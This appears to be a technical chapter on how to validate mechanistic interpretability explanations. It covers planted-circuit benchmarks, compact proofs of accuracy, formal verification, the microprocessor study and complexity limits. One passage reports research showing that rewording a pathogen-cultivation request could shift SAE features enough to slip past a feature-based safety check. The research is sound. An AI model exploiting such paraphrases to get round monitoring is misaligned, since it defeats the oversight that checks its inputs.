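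New data are easy to get for tasks such as arithmetic or choosing between two names, because a short program can write thousands of prompts. They are much harder to get for rare behaviour, such as a failure that has occurred only 20 times. If the analyst used all 20 cases to build the explanation, they should present it as a hypothesis and state in advance what it predicts for the next case.

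## How full access to the internals changes validation

Researchers can observe a neural network exactly, reproduce experiments on it perfectly, and intervene anywhere in it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. Most sciences couldn't run the tests in the previous section. A neuroscientist, for example, can't replay a thought with one region's activity copied from another thought, or build a second brain that lacks the mechanism under study. The table compares a network with a human brain and with a population of people.

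| | Neural network | Brain | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common causes | None, if the analyst can read every activation | Likely, because scanners miss most of the activity | Likely, unless the researcher assigns treatments at random |
| Measurement noise | Almost none | Large | Varies, but seldom negligible |
| Repeating an intervention on the same case | Gives the same result | May give another result, because the brain has changed | Often impossible |
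| Observing both outcomes for one case | Possible, by running the same input twice | Impossible | Impossible |
| Cost | A run or two per intervention | Scanner time and volunteers | Many participants, often for years |
| Constructing a comparison system | Easy, by randomising or retraining the weights | Only in simulation | A randomised control group, but not people who lack the mechanism |

(The noise is "almost" none because chips sometimes add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits.)

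Dynamic causal modelling, which Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced in 2003, shows how much extra work limited access creates. Researchers use it to infer how brain regions influence each other, often from functional MRI scans. If z is the activity in a few regions and u is the set of experimental inputs, such as pictures shown to a volunteer, the basic model is

dz/dt = (A + u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …)z + Cu

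A gives the strength of each connection, the B terms describe how each input changes those connections, and C gives the direct effect of the inputs on the regions. Researchers don't observe z directly, because the scanner measures blood oxygen, which peaks several seconds after the neural activity. They therefore need another model to convert z into the expected signal.

They then write down several possible wiring diagrams and compare them by their evidence:

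p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | parameters, model) p(parameters | model) d(parameters)

The model evidence averages the fit over all the parameter values that the model allowed in advance, which penalises flexibility. A model that predicted ten equally likely outcomes has an evidence of 0.1 when one of them occurs, while a model that predicted only that outcome has an evidence of 1. By convention, a difference of 3 in the natural log of the evidence, or odds of about 20 to 1, is strong support.

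Suppose we had to study the three-input network in a similar way, measuring its output with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. When we swap h from (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1), Model 1 (a AND b first) predicts 1 and Model 2 (b AND c first) predicts 0. Each measurement would add 0.5 to the log evidence for Model 1 on average, so we would need about six to reach 3. Without the noise, one measurement is enough. If we couldn't make the swap, as is usually the case with a brain, no number of measurements would distinguish the models, because they agree on every ordinary input.

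Analysts can still disagree when measurements are exact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups got different results from the same brain data and the same question. The same problem occurs in neural networks, even without noise, because the circuits analysts find can change with their settings. Model evidence also ranks only the candidates on the list, as Bayes' rule did for the swaps.

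### Testing every input

If a network is small enough, an analyst can test every case. The 64 swaps in the three-input example are all the possible swaps of h, so Model 1's perfect score there is exact, not an estimate. Researchers have even enumerated the explanations of tiny XOR networks.

Exhaustive checking quickly becomes infeasible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks that pick the largest of several numbers between 0 and 63. The longest sequences they could feasibly check in full had four numbers, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The number of base–source pairs is the square of the number of inputs, about 280 trillion.

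GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts. At a million runs per second, testing them all would take about 200,000 years.

Even testing every input doesn't cover every intervention, because an experimenter can set h to infinitely many values that no input produces.

### Planting a known mechanism

Researchers can also build a network whose mechanism they know and check whether an interpretability method finds it. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles short programs into transformers. Researchers know the mechanism of these transformers because the compiler put every component in place.

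However, compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note that compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, never represent several features in the same space, and use only a small part of their activations. A method could do well on such a network by picking out the parts that aren't zero.

Gupta and colleagues therefore planted the mechanisms through training. Geiger and colleagues had already trained networks on interchange interventions in 2022, so that swapping an aligned part gave the output the high-level model predicted. But that method never intervenes on the unaligned parts. Suppose the input c in the three-input network reaches the output through an extra unit, u = c. Every swap of h still gives the result Model 1 predicts, so the network would satisfy this training objective. But copying u from (1,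 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0, even though u isn't part of the explanation.

The stricter method in InterpBench also swaps parts outside the planted mechanism and penalises the network if its output changes. Of InterpBench's 86 transformers, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU. For the 16 main networks, training continued until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data.

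To see whether these networks were realistic, Gupta and colleagues compared them with networks trained normally on the same tasks. In the example they show, the weights had very similar distributions. They also ran ACDC, the automated circuit search that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. They then ablated the components ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy at different cut-offs. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the planted networks' accuracy followed that of the normal networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

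This is decent evidence that the planted networks are more realistic than Tracr's, but they are still unrealistic. Training until every swap succeeds tends to remove duplicates and backups, because a duplicate such as h′ makes some swaps of h fail. Language models have backups, which are one of the main reasons their circuits are hard to find. Each planted network also does only one small task. In 2024, Anders and Garriga-Alonso proposed benchmarks with known circuits in which components serve more than one purpose, which would address part of this limitation.

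Planting can also disadvantage particular methods. On the 16 main networks, ACDC was significantly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand hadn't shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, while the version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. But EAP depends on gradients, and the planted networks had very small ones, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores.

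Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the right circuits in these simple networks won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art models. That is a reasonable presumption, but these networks have small gradients, so a method might fail on them for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere.

The planted answer may not be entirely right either. When the researchers set components outside the mechanism to zero, instead of swapping in their values from other inputs, some of them affected the output. Training only makes these components constant on the task's inputs, and later layers can come to rely on that constant. For example, if a unit always outputs 0.5 and the next layer subtracts 0.5, swapping in the unit's value from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes the result.

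### Proving a bound from the weights

Because the weights are known, researchers can sometimes prove how well a network performs without running it on every input. Gross and colleagues call their version a compact proof. It consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

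An explanation of the network helps by showing which calculations the program can skip. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume the worst case. The argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can make the bound b too low to be useful but can't make it false. None of the scores in the earlier sections has this property.

They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. All of them worked in much the same way:

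1. The head pays more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38.
2. It copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to the attention.
3. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output.

The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies they tried. The operation counts are rounded to powers of two.

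| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic: treat the paths through the network separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Attention is a weighted average, so if the network is right on (5, 5, 40, 20), (12, 12, 40, 20) and the other simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, it must also be right on (5, 12, 40, 20).

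The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three values by taking the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. This loses accuracy when the worst cases can't occur together. For example, if y is between 0 and 10 and z is either −0.1 or 0.1, the true minimum of (10 − y) + (y + z) is 9.9. Minimising the two brackets separately gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, because this uses y = 10 in the first and y = 0 in the second. The averaging trick moves the average effect of y into the first bracket, which becomes 10 whatever y is. The second bracket is then just z, and the bound is 9.9 again. In the networks, the trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

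The proof guarantees only 70% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time, because the explanation leaves too much unaccounted for to rule out errors on the other 30% of inputs. But the proof is about 67 million times shorter than running every sequence, and most proofs that short guarantee much less, in one case an accuracy of 0.0003%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion paper on explanatory virtues, suggests using such proofs to assess any causal explanation of a network. It treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of simplicity. We need both, because the proof with the tightest bound simply runs the network on every input and explains nothing. There is some evidence that tighter bounds also go with better explanations. Many of the sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number,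 and the bounds tended to be tighter for networks where this assumption was closer to true.

### Extending proofs to larger networks

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. If ε is the largest possible error in the explanation's account of one layer, K is the most that the next layer can stretch a difference, and t is the new error made in that layer, then the bound after it is

new ε = Kε + t

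With K = 2 and t = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. The actual errors may partly cancel and stay tiny, but we can't assume that in a proof without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this formula to automatically turn a learned dictionary into a proof. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it uses one set of features to rebuild the activations at many layers. The resulting bound was informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, even a children's-story model with only 33 million parameters.

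Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers added a training penalty to discourage this. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without it. The same paper reports a 2025 result from Wu and colleagues, in which a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations, a type of algebra problem, gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

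Other researchers prove narrower claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier, a program that can prove a network's output stays within limits for every input in a continuous region. They give a circuit and the full network the same input and have the verifier try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any input in the region. When searching for a circuit, they remove a component only if the proof succeeds without it.

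In a classifier of handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits found by testing sample inputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the verified circuits did, because the search rejects any that don't. The verified circuits were larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

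An analyst can't learn from proofs or planted mechanisms which variables to look for in a new network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data would be enough. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They could record every transistor without noise while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

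They also removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Removal had no effect on any of the games for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three for 1,560. Removing any one of the rest stopped one or two games, in some cases only Donkey Kong. The transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that carry out basic operations, so the result doesn't show that their function is specific to that game.

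The other methods, including correlations between transistors and a search for the main patterns in their activity, also gave plausible results. Some of the patterns matched real features of the chip, such as its clock signal. But together the methods didn't reveal how the chip organises its processing, which engineers already understand well. The researchers had plenty of data, but they were working at the level of transistors, and a useful explanation of the chip has variables like "the number stored in this register".

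The study shows that recording everything and removing transistors one at a time don't reveal what a group of transistors might be computing. Other methods might still work. Someone who already suspected that a group added two numbers could have tested the idea by swapping the transistors' states between runs and checking the sums.

### Inputs nobody has tried

An analyst with full access can run the network on any input but still has to choose which inputs to test. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether the features that SAEs and transcoders show for a sentence remain when the sentence is paraphrased. In one example, the strongest features for a request were about cultivating a pathogen, but after a minor change of wording they were about workplace culture. A safety check that relied on those features would have let the reworded request through.

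For GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the Jaccard overlap between the 20 strongest features to 0.27 in the worst layer. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two shared features out of 20. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the network, because its next-token prediction also changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases.

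Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the SAE's error over a whole region of activations that contains the paraphrases:

largest difference between any entry of x and SAE(x) ≤ δ, for every x in the region

The researchers retrained one of GPT-2's SAEs to make this easier to prove, which reduced the verified bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest. The verifiers also can't yet track the region from the input through the whole model, so the researchers had to construct a new region at each layer.

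*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about attention heads from one input to a neighbourhood around it. It can also certify a property of several heads by adding the worst case for each. The resulting bound is valid but may be loose, as in the max-of-four proofs, because the worst cases may not occur together.

All these certificates apply only inside the region. A request in another language, or one hidden inside a story, is probably outside it.

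### States that no input produces

Full access also lets researchers put a network into states it would never reach by itself. The swap that separated Models 1 and 2 relied on such a state. An explanation's purpose determines whether it has to predict the network's response in these states.

Hadad and colleagues limit the problem by letting the parts outside a circuit take only combinations of values that some input in a chosen region could produce, and they require the circuit to work for all of these combinations. On the digit classifier, 58% of circuits found with zero ablation and 56% of those found with mean ablation passed this test. But the values inside the circuit still come from a different input, so the combined state may be one that no single input produces.

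### Questions that take too long to answer

Knowing which states a network can reach would help, but this can be very hard to work out. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input and one output ever gives a non-zero output. No known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists think none exists. Deciding whether an internal unit ever switches on is just as hard, because we can treat that unit as the output of the layers before it.

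All the weights are known in this problem, and running the network on any one number is easy, but the question is hard to answer because it covers every number. If the network's output is made of straight-line pieces, each layer can double the number of pieces, so 20 layers can produce about a million, and any one of them might contain an exception.

Finding circuits is hard too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons. Many are intractable, often even when some features of the network or circuit are small or an approximate answer would do. The paper also identifies more modest questions that can be answered efficiently.

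A circuit is quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. A binary search over an ordered list of components can find one. The full list works and an empty one doesn't, so repeatedly halving the gap between a length that works and one that fails leads to a circuit that breaks when its last component is removed. For the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 checks. Ensuring that every edge is essential could take on the order of a billion checks with the method Hadad and colleagues describe.

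Even then, the circuit may contain parts it doesn't need. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, the correct output is x₂ and the circuit computes x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that works.

These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may be easier, and heuristic searches often find something useful. But an analyst usually can't claim that no smaller or better circuit exists.

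### When only part of the network is available

Outsiders often can't see inside a commercial model, and researchers sometimes have saved activations from only a few layers. The table shows what they can still check.

| Access | What an analyst can test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Predictions about behaviour on new or edited inputs | How the network computes its outputs |
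| Reading some activations | Whether these activations could carry a proposed variable | Whether the output depends on them |
| Reading and setting some activations | How changing them affects the output | What the other activations do |

With access only to outputs, we can still reject a causal model that makes a wrong prediction. Correct predictions support a claim about the network's behaviour. If a causal model correctly predicts the output on 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most about 0.3% of prompts from the same distribution. But several mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so correct predictions alone don't show which one the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a similar limit in cognitive science helped motivate brain imaging.

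Reading the unit h on a few ordinary runs is enough to show that it can't carry b AND c. An analyst who can't see the other units can't rule out that one of them does.

Hidden common causes also become a problem again. If h computed a AND b but had no outgoing connections, and an unrecorded copy, h′, affected y instead, every recording of h and y would look the same as in the original network.

Suppose the analyst can set h but not h′. Removing h on the input (1, 1, 1) leaves the output at 1, which could be either because h is disconnected or because h and h′ are duplicates, each sufficient for the output. The analyst can distinguish these cases by switching h on for the input (0, 1, 1), which raises the output to 1 in the duplicate network from earlier but has no effect if h is disconnected. The analyst can therefore sometimes detect a hidden duplicate without access to it.

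Studying an open model in place of a closed one is riskier than having the company run interventions that outsiders specify and send back the results. GPT-2 and Pythia models appear to use different circuits for the same simple task, so similar outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The outsiders could include some activation swaps in which the base and source are the same input. These should leave the output unchanged, and if they don't, the code that performs the swaps has a fault.
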